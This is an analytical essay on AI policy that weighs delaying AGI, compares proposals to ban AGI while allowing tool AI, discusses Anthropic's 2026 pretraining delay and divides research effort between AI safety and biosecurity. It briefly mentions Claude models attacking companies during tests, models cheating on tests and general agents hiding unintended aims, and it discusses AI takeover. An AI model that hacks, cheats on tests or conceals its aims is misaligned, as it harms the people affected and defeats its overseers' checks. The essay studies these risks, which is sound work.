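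If the delay itself caused the rise, for example because engineers moved from AGI to autonomous weapons, all of it would count against the delay. If the rise would have happened anyway, only the part that AGI would have prevented would count. If AGI would have halved these risks from the moment it arrived, the delay would add a risk of about 2.7%, and AGI risk would have to fall to about 7.5% to offset this.

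A ten-year delay could also carry much more risk if it covers the most dangerous period in biology than if it ends before then. This is a reason to slow down dangerous biology along with AGI, or to speed up defences against biological threats. If better screening and cleaner air held the background risk at 0.1% a year, the delay would again carry a risk of only 1%.

Never building AGI, unlike delaying it, would avoid the transition risk, but the background risk would keep accumulating. At 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe over a thousand years would be 63%. Economists have used this kind of reasoning to argue for faster technological progress in general. According to Bostrom's summary, a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which it can build doomsday technologies but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could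 shorten this period and improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it increased risk in the short term. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) models state and transition risks separately.

The argument is weaker as a case against delaying AGI. People can keep getting richer and spending more on safety while they wait for it, and hurrying through a transition doesn't make it less dangerous. It is also hard to believe that the risk would stay constant for a thousand years, because people who had survived centuries of dangerous biology would presumably have learned to control it.

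### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom's 2026 paper comes closer to recommending haste. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths.

In his simplest model, people alive today can expect to live another 40 years on average. With superintelligence, they would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases average life expectancy as long as

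1,400 × (1 − *x*) > 40,

which means *x* must be below about 97%.

That model allows only two choices: launch now or never. Bostrom then lets people wait for AGI to become safer. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, while the yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, the best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

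If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about eight months. With the same figures, someone who wanted only to minimise the risk of extinction, and who put the background risk at 0.1% a year, would wait about 29 years. The two formulas are nearly the same, but Bostrom's gives a much shorter wait because it counts ordinary deaths, at 2.5% a year, as the harm of waiting. That rate is 25 times the background risk in the other calculation.

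He deliberately simplifies by taking this "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work, so his paper doesn't try to determine whether delay lowers total existential risk. A reader who cares about both living people and future generations would want to wait longer than eight months, but perhaps not 29 years.

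The best launch date also depends on other assumptions. Valuing future years less than present ones generally favours a longer wait, because most of the 1,400 years are far away. If life after AGI would be much better than life now, the best date is sooner. People who are more averse to risking their lives should wait longer, while old and seriously ill people have the most to gain from an early launch. Bostrom also points out that people would lose much less by waiting if there were an effective treatment for ageing that didn't depend on AGI. If they were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they would lose less by waiting 50 years than they now lose by waiting ten. He doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is.

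Bostrom considers whether narrower AI could make the world more dangerous just before AGI, which would favour a shorter wait. Specialised systems might spread the ability to make bioweapons, enable huge swarms of drones or destabilise politics. But when he doubled the yearly death rate to 5%, the best delay became only modestly shorter. In a population of eight billion, that increase is 200 million extra deaths a year, so narrower AI would have to become extraordinarily destructive to change his conclusions by much.

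His most useful point for policy is that a month's pause could be worth more just after AGI becomes possible than before. He expects safety research to go fastest at that stage, because researchers can test the actual system and use it to help with the work. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

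But a developer can only pause at that stage if nobody else is about to deploy, and Bostrom notes that the leading company is only a few months ahead. Speeding up beforehand would also leave less time for defences that don't depend on AGI, such as air filtration or screening of DNA orders. Bostrom doesn't think his analysis supports any particular policy on its own, and warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good.

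### Proposals that ban AGI and allow tools

Some proposals would hold back AGI without holding back AI as a whole. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes capping the computing power used to train any one system at 10²⁷ operations, somewhat above the largest training runs of early 2025, and the power used to run it at 10²⁰ operations per second. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would also face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Tool AI could keep developing, and Aguirre thinks it could provide most of what people want from AGI.

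*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It would ban AI that can break out of its environment and AI that improves other AI at machine speed. It would also license the most powerful systems and limit how generally capable they could become. After those 20 years, with international institutions in place and a better scientific understanding of AI, people could develop more powerful systems.

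The two proposals leave different dangers in place. The table is approximate because much would depend on how regulators applied the rules.

| System | *Keep the Future Human* | *A Narrow Path* |
|---|---|---|
| Biology model from a university | Allowed, with rules that depend on its risk and use | Allowed in most cases |
| Agent that can hack into computers | Allowed below the caps, with liability if it is also general and highly capable | Banned if it can break out of its environment |
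| Agent that does AI research | Allowed below the caps, with the same liability | Banned if it improves AI at machine speed |
| Autonomous drone | Mostly a matter for other laws | Mostly a matter for other laws |
| Open-weight model that people already have | Hard to reach | Hard to reach |

ControlAI's proposal would do more about hacking than Aguirre's, because it bans a dangerous ability instead of relying mainly on size limits. The Claude models that attacked real companies during tests would probably have been illegal under it. Aguirre's proposal offers more of a framework for specialised systems, but its caps wouldn't affect biology models, which need far less computing power than the caps allow. Neither proposal would stop someone from misusing an existing tool, so both would need to be paired with DNA screening, better security and other protections.

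These gaps aren't a reason to reject the proposals, which mainly aim to prevent AGI. By the break-even formula, if AGI risk really fell from 10% to zero, the risk from narrower AI would have to more than quadruple from 3% to cancel the gain. But the gaps would matter more if the ban encouraged people to put the same money and talent into tools, as Aguirre wants. Most of these tools would be harmless or useful, and governments could reduce the danger from the rest by funding medicine and software repair while restricting work on the few kinds of biology model that mainly increase the danger of pathogens.

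The bans might also break down. Companies would still profit by turning tools into agents, and a fixed limit on computing power becomes less strict as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, after ten years a system at the cap could do what would have required about 1,000 times the cap at the start. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, or the policy would become a delay of unknown length. Bostrom warns that AI capability could jump suddenly if a pause ends after years of progress in chips and algorithms. People would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems.

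### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject organising policy around AGI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods to suit them, which took about 40 years. On this view, a powerful new model doesn't immediately give anyone power over the world, and people will have many opportunities to notice and correct problems.

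Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They liken restrictions on AI to nuclear non-proliferation, and think such restrictions will fail as powerful models become cheaper to build. Restrictions have to work on every capable developer, while defences work whichever model an attacker uses. For example, a language model that writes a persuasive email can't detect whether the sender plans to use it for fraud, but the recipient's email provider can check where the email came from and where its links lead.

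They also think restricting who may offer powerful AI can make society more fragile. If only a few companies are licensed, hospitals and power companies will depend on the same few models, and one flaw could affect all of them at once. A government that limited the number of developers would need to take extra care with backups and manual controls.

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to build resilience fits the dangers from narrower AI well. Much of it would be worth doing even if AGI never arrived, such as protecting infrastructure and requiring companies to report incidents. But resilience takes time to build, and many operators were unprepared for the PHP flaws of October 2026. Resilience is also much less reassuring in the case of an AI takeover, because people can recover only if they still have the power to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of catastrophe too speculative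 to justify drastic restrictions. Their confidence rests largely on the expectation that adoption will be slow, but companies have given agents access to code and the internet much faster than factories adopted electric motors.

The delay calculation gives supporters of delay an extra reason to want resilience, although people often present resilience and restriction as rivals. If better defences cut the background risk from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, the background risk over a ten-year delay falls from 1% to 0.5%. Defences also help if the delay fails and AGI arrives early. The two policies conflict mainly over money, political attention and open-weight models, which spread defensive tools as well as dangerous ones.

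### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed a pause for years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". But he thought current models were a rich source of evidence, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

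On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees were to move from training and running models to projects that include alignment. Anthropic continued to sell its existing models.

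Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small largely because the rest of Anthropic's research continues while the training run is delayed.

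Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research. Lifland expects this to matter more. If Anthropic kept the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep working with the best model already available, which would be only slightly worse. All of these figures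 come from one model, so they aren't independent estimates.

None of these measures comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver ought to stop. He had read Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow down to 50 km/h, but after the second essay he thought 85 km/h would have been more accurate.

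The November delay is also far too short to move much risk elsewhere. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, three more days without AGI add a risk of about 1 in 120,000. Even a tiny improvement in alignment would outweigh that. The improvement in security could also reduce risks from narrower AI, since a thief who copied a model's weights could remove its safeguards and use it for hacking or biology. Most of the benefit will depend on what Anthropic does with the six weeks and the extra 100 people, and very little on when dangerous capabilities arrive.

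Lifland and Amodei disagree about how long a useful delay would have to be. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. If AGI risk fell by a tenth each year, as in the earlier example, halving it would take more than six years. For a delay of a year or two to help as much as Amodei hopes, alignment would therefore have to progress much faster, and nobody has yet shown that studying current models can make that happen.

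Either delay would be difficult for the United States to manage alone. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate a slowdown by both countries. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without falling behind.

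## How should research capacity be divided between kinds of AI?

Anthropic plans to move more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other projects. About 600 people worldwide worked on technical AI safety in 2025, so the move could enlarge the field by as much as a sixth. In biosecurity, the same number of new people would more than double the group that works full-time on preventing the worst catastrophes.

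### Counting the people

The figure of 600 comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which also estimated that 500 people worked on AI policy, governance and advocacy. Both figures are full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. The author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. For the 2025 estimates, the author listed about 120 organisations, looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made "an intuitive guess".

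The true total is probably higher. One reader noticed that the author's estimates for past years had risen since 2022 and suggested that the current count might be 50% to 100% too low. The author replied that a change of method explained part of the rise. Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, compared with the 10 listed, and a reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought dozens of organisations were missing. The count is particularly incomplete for Chinese groups. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025.

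It's also unclear how many of the 600 work on AGI-specific risk. *PSA*, a post from June 2026, argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, because most safety researchers test models, monitor them or study how they go wrong. A commenter disagreed and put the number doing "direct alignment work" at a few hundred, including people who work on today's models. The dispute is mostly about whether lessons from current models will apply to superintelligence. Much of the field's work also makes today's agents safer, so the headcount can't be split neatly between AGI and narrower AI.

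The only figure for biosecurity is an insider's estimate. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs biosecurity grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies that would cover the worst cases. That excludes the far larger number who work in public health, vaccine research and ordinary biodefence. It also isn't a count of people who work on AI and biology together, a group that is growing fast from a small base. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio's AI team tripled in 2025.

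### Counting the money

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest charitable funder of AI safety, and it also funds biosecurity. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) gives totals for both.

| Field | People in 2025 | Coefficient Giving, 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, including security and training programmes | About 600 | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
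| AI policy, governance and advocacy | About 500 | Not given separately | Not given separately | Not given separately |
| Biosecurity | Fewer than 100 on the worst cases | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |

In 2024 and 2025, AI safety received between five and six times as much funding as biosecurity. Funding for both has grown very quickly since then. In 2026, one grant of $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organisation, was about as large as all of that year's biosecurity grants up to September combined.

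Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated in November, covers 13 funders. Its figures add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of the entries are guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November. It leaves out government funding and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, which could be a large part of total spending.

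Much more money may follow. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that a further $40 billion a year depended on two AI companies listing on the stock market, though most of such a large sum would presumably go to other causes. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, notes that Anthropic has since listed its shares, but suspects that the largest donors have much of their wealth in AI. Chen asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher.

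A financial crash would probably cut funding for alignment and biosecurity at the same time, but it wouldn't reduce the risks equally. Progress towards AGI might slow, while biology models that people had already downloaded would work as well as before. That is a reason to pay for some biological defences while money is plentiful.

### What each kind of AI calls for

General agents can have unintended aims and hide them, so reducing the danger requires people who can train large models, design tests that a model won't recognise as tests, and monitor agents as they work. It also requires interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour. Most of these people have backgrounds in machine learning, and they need a lot of computing power. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets.

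Alignment research offers little protection against misuse of a model that only predicts protein sequences, because such a model has no plans to correct. Preventing misuse requires someone with knowledge of virology or protein science to judge which predictions would help an attacker, and someone to decide who may use the model. Carter and Wheeler interviewed more than 20 experts for *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* and recommended work on both problems. They proposed, among other things, a managed access platform that would give legitimate scientists computing resources and convenient software in return for oversight. Running one would require people who can check identities, investigate odd requests and handle appeals, and these skills are more common in bank fraud departments than in AI laboratories.

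Carter and Wheeler also suggest leaving data on viruses and toxins out of training, and attaching to each design a signed record of how the user produced it. A DNA company could use the record to judge what a customer intended. Both ideas need biologists as well as programmers. A vaccine developer may need the virus data, for example, and only a specialist could say which parts are safe to include.

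People who combine such skills are rare. A workshop report from CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a "near absence" of people working where public and private biosecurity meet. SecureBio's AI team has responded by hiring across virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy.

General and specialised models both need security engineers and incident responders. Much the same precautions would protect the weights of a chatbot and a restricted biology model from theft. If a developer discovers misuse of an agent or a design tool, someone has to preserve the evidence, close the account and warn anyone at risk.

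### Work that serves several kinds

In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) looked for measures against AI-enabled biological threats from both general models and design tools. They collected proposals from earlier reports, judged feasibility and likely impact, and chose seven groups of measures to develop first. Some apply to the models, such as removing dangerous knowledge, filtering the inputs and outputs of design tools, and paying people who find flaws in safeguards. Others apply to the physical world, including enforcing existing controls on materials and equipment, improving disease surveillance, and checking logs before a company makes DNA.

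Like DNA screening, the other physical measures work whichever kind of AI an attacker uses.

Better measurement would also help with several kinds of AI. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts at a meeting on AI and biology said testing was falling behind the development of frontier models, partly because biological data are uncertain and laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge. Developers therefore can't easily tell which models need strong safeguards. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026) describes a project to find out how closely AI benchmark scores match what people can do in a real laboratory. Even finding a poor match would be valuable, because companies and governments now base decisions on those scores.

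Some defences need factories and warehouses more than researchers. Snyder-Beattie wants to stockpile reusable rubber respirators, which block most airborne pathogens. Each could cost $10 and last 20 years in storage, which works out to 50 cents per person per year. He estimates that $300 million would buy 30 million of them for people who would have to leave home in a severe pandemic, such as power and water workers. Coefficient Giving committed more than that to AI safety in August 2026 alone.

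No project covers every risk. Respirators can't stop an AI agent from breaking into a hospital's computers, and monitoring such agents does nothing about a person who runs an open biology model at home. Security and incident response probably cover the most, since both can limit misbehaviour by the AI itself as well as theft and misuse.

### Why the larger risk need not get everyone

The best field for a new researcher depends on how much one more person would help there, so it may not always be AGI, even if AGI is the larger danger. An extra person usually helps less as a field grows, because the first people can take the most promising projects.

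An invented example makes this precise. There are 1,200 researchers and two risks, and risk reduction grows with the logarithm of staff. The coefficient is 10 for the larger risk and 2 for the smaller one, in arbitrary units. With *x* people on the larger risk and *y* on the smaller, the total reduction, apart from a constant, is

10 ln *x* + 2 ln *y*, where *x* + *y* = 1,200.

Each doubling of staff is worth 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9 units, on the larger risk and about 1.4 on the smaller. But going from 1,000 to 2,000 people on the larger risk takes ten times as many new people as going from 100 to 200 on the smaller.

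One more person adds about 10/*x* units in the larger field and 2/*y* in the smaller. If these amounts differ, moving someone to the field with the higher value would help, so at the best split they must be equal:

10/*x* = 2/*y*, which gives *x* = 5*y*.

The best split is therefore 1,000 and 200. Other splits change the value of the next person hired:

| Staff on the larger risk | Staff on the smaller risk | Value of the next person, larger risk | Value of the next person, smaller risk | Smaller compared with larger |
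|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 300 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.6 times |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.010 | 0.010 | Equal |
| 1,100 | 100 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 2.2 times |
| 1,150 | 50 | 0.009 | 0.040 | 4.6 times |
| 1,190 | 10 | 0.008 | 0.200 | 24 times |

If 1,150 people work on the larger risk and 50 on the smaller one, someone choosing a career would do over four times as much good in the smaller field, even though the larger risk has five times the coefficient. This advantage would disappear once 150 people had moved to the smaller field. A slogan such as "biosecurity is neglected" can therefore go out of date within a few years, especially when funding doubles annually.

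Small mistakes in the split do little harm. With 1,100 researchers in one field and 100 in the other, the total is only 0.43 units below the best possible, about what 44 extra, well-placed researchers would add. With 1,190 and 10, it would take about 510 extra researchers to make up the loss. Avoiding an almost empty field is more important than finding the exact ratio.

The model is clearly flawed for very small fields. It would always assign someone to a risk, however trivial, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In real fields, the tenth hire might also add more than the first, since some work, such as running a virology laboratory, needs more than three people. The coefficients are another weakness because they combine the size of a risk with how easy it is to reduce, so a huge risk that nobody knows how to reduce could have a small coefficient.

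The coefficients also depend on each other, because preventing a pandemic does less good if AGI causes a catastrophe anyway. If AGI had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe whatever anyone did, the smaller coefficient would fall from 2 to about 0.2, and the best split would be about 1,176 and 24.

### Applying the model to biosecurity

Snyder-Beattie makes a similar argument. He puts the risk of human extinction from a biological catastrophe in our lifetimes at 1% to 3%. He thinks that even if AI has a 30% chance of causing extinction, working on biosecurity can be as good a choice as working on AI, because biosecurity is so neglected and cheap defences could work.

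The AI safety count is 1,100 people and his biosecurity estimate is fewer than 100, a ratio of at least 11 to 1. Suppose the coefficients in the formula are proportional to his risk estimates. With a 30% risk from AI and a 3% risk from biology, their ratio is 10 to 1, and the next person in biosecurity is worth at least 1.1 times as much as the next person in AI safety. With a 1% risk from biology, the same calculation gives about 0.4 times. The smaller number of people in biosecurity therefore roughly makes up for the smaller risk at the top of his range. At the bottom, biological risk would have to be two or three times easier to reduce for the next person to be worth as much in biosecurity as in AI safety.

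He may well be right that it is easier. Respirators and clean air work by known physics, but nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Someone who put AI extinction risk at 10%, Ord's figure for existential risk from AI, would also need much less convincing. But the 1% to 3% covers all biological catastrophes, including those that don't involve AI, and 100 people may be a poor measure of effort in a field that can borrow so much from public health.

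The formula also assumes that people are interchangeable, but few are. A virologist, for example, would take years to become useful in interpretability. The formula is more relevant to donors, students and people with general skills such as management, security or policy. In the short term, the best division depends heavily on who is available.

Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that measures to reduce biological risk exist but that the teams to build them don't. If so, money alone will not fix the balance of research capacity, because someone has to found those teams first.

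### What 59 summit attendees wanted

In February 2026, organisers of a summit on existential security asked invitees where their community should put more effort. The published results cover 59 people who agreed to share their answers. Respondents rated each area from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

Respondents' strongest preference was for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent dictatorship, with a mean of +0.78. Of the 59, 43 wanted more or much more. Misaligned AI takeover had a mean of −0.14, a slight preference for less work. People who gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, but those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

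That split makes sense if the people with shorter timelines think alignment has to succeed soon or not at all. Probably few respondents wanted less work on misalignment in absolute terms, which would be harder to explain given a median estimate of a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment this century. One critic pointed out that the question was ambiguous. Some respondents may have imagined extra resources for everything, while others may have divided a fixed total and had to reduce something. Someone dividing a fixed total could answer −1 for misalignment and still think it deserved the most researchers.

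Respondents chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy, corporate campaigns, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. A separate poll at the same event had only 16 volunteers, too few to show much. They ranked biological risk fifth of nine areas in which to place a highly capable person, behind concentration of power, misalignment, the effect of AI on public reasoning, and governance after AGI.

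One respondent argued for less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably handle it. CGSR's workshop report gives reason to doubt this, describing White House interest in biosecurity as a boom-and-bust cycle that has lasted nearly 30 years and six administrations. Governments may have lost interest by the time design tools become dangerous, which is a risk for a field that relies on them for funding.

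Attendees broadly agreed in their memos that talent limits AI safety more than money does. The shortage is mainly of experienced people. Research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, several times the number of technical researchers in the 2025 count, but there are too few senior researchers to supervise them. Funders have the same difficulty, and Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint. An experienced manager who made it possible to hire five juniors could therefore do more for either field than a sixth junior.

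Critics objected mainly to who was invited. One attendee said the organisers had selected heavily for people who already shared particular views, and estimated that this group represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He added that the reading list included widely read memos favouring more work on human takeover, so the survey partly measured the memos' influence. The organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Another critic thought the group mixed real leaders with people who mostly follow them.

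Given these objections, +0.78 is evidence of what one influential community wants to fund, but only weak evidence of where the next researcher would do the most good. A survey of virologists or security engineers would probably have produced a different list. The objections don't make human takeover less important.

### Which models the law covers

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The strictest duties apply to those with systemic risk, which the law presumes to include any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The code of practice for these models covers biological and other weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so it addresses both misuse and misalignment.

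A model that only reads and writes DNA sequences would normally not count as general-purpose under the Act, however dangerous it was. The Act also excludes models developed solely for scientific research, as many university biology models are. If an agent operates a biology model, the rules for general-purpose models can apply to the agent but usually not to the biology model.

American rules leave a similar gap. The Belfer Center describes US safeguards on frontier models as mostly voluntary. California's 2025 frontier AI law applies to general models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. Evo 2, one of the largest genome models, took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of California's threshold.

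Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI instead set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models in general but only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded the lower threshold about 20 times over, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, shortly before the model came out. Computing power is a crude guide to biological danger, since a small model trained on the right virus data could be more dangerous than a large one trained on plants. A rule based on training data or tested abilities would track the danger more closely, though it would be harder to enforce.

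Lawmakers may catch up first at the stage where designs become physical. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports the first serious bipartisan US legislation to require DNA screening. Such a law would also cover designs from models that fall below every threshold.

### Who does the testing

Regulators also need people who can test models. In the 2025 count, Britain's AI Security Institute had about 75 people, the European AI Office 50 and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation 10. These figures are rough guesses and now out of date, but they suggest that governments had few people for the work. Britain's institute has mostly published tests of general models, including tests of their hacking ability, tendency to cheat and safeguard strength. That focus is reasonable for agents, but no government institute has a comparable public record of testing specialised biology models.

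The United States has begun to examine several AI risks together. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, met for the first time in October. It commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and assigned an official, Emil Michael, to set up incident reporting. A single reporting system could serve both general and specialised AI if it also covers the universities and small laboratories that build specialised models. The experts in MIT's Delphi study did not hold these institutions primarily responsible.

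RAND is trying to fill part of the gap with its Risk Index Observatory. Its earlier index rated 57 biological tools only once, so it began to go out of date on publication. The observatory will assess new tools as developers release them, recording what each can do, how easily people can get it and how they might misuse it. RAND eventually plans to find tools through automated web searches and have a specialised language model read their technical descriptions, so that experts can concentrate on the most worrying tools. The public will see summaries, while trusted government users will get detailed assessments and early warnings.

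Developers will also get a calculator that takes a model's features and release plans, estimates the risk and suggests safeguards. Only about 3% of biology models have documented safeguards, and the calculator could help university teams that have no security staff. But RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate, and a developer could ignore it. An automated reading of technical descriptions could also miss abilities that developers didn't notice or chose not to mention, so governments would still need laboratories that can safely test the few most worrying tools.

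Someone also has to act on warnings. The international unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, has four staff and a budget of $2.2 million a year, according to Scharfman and Strahle.
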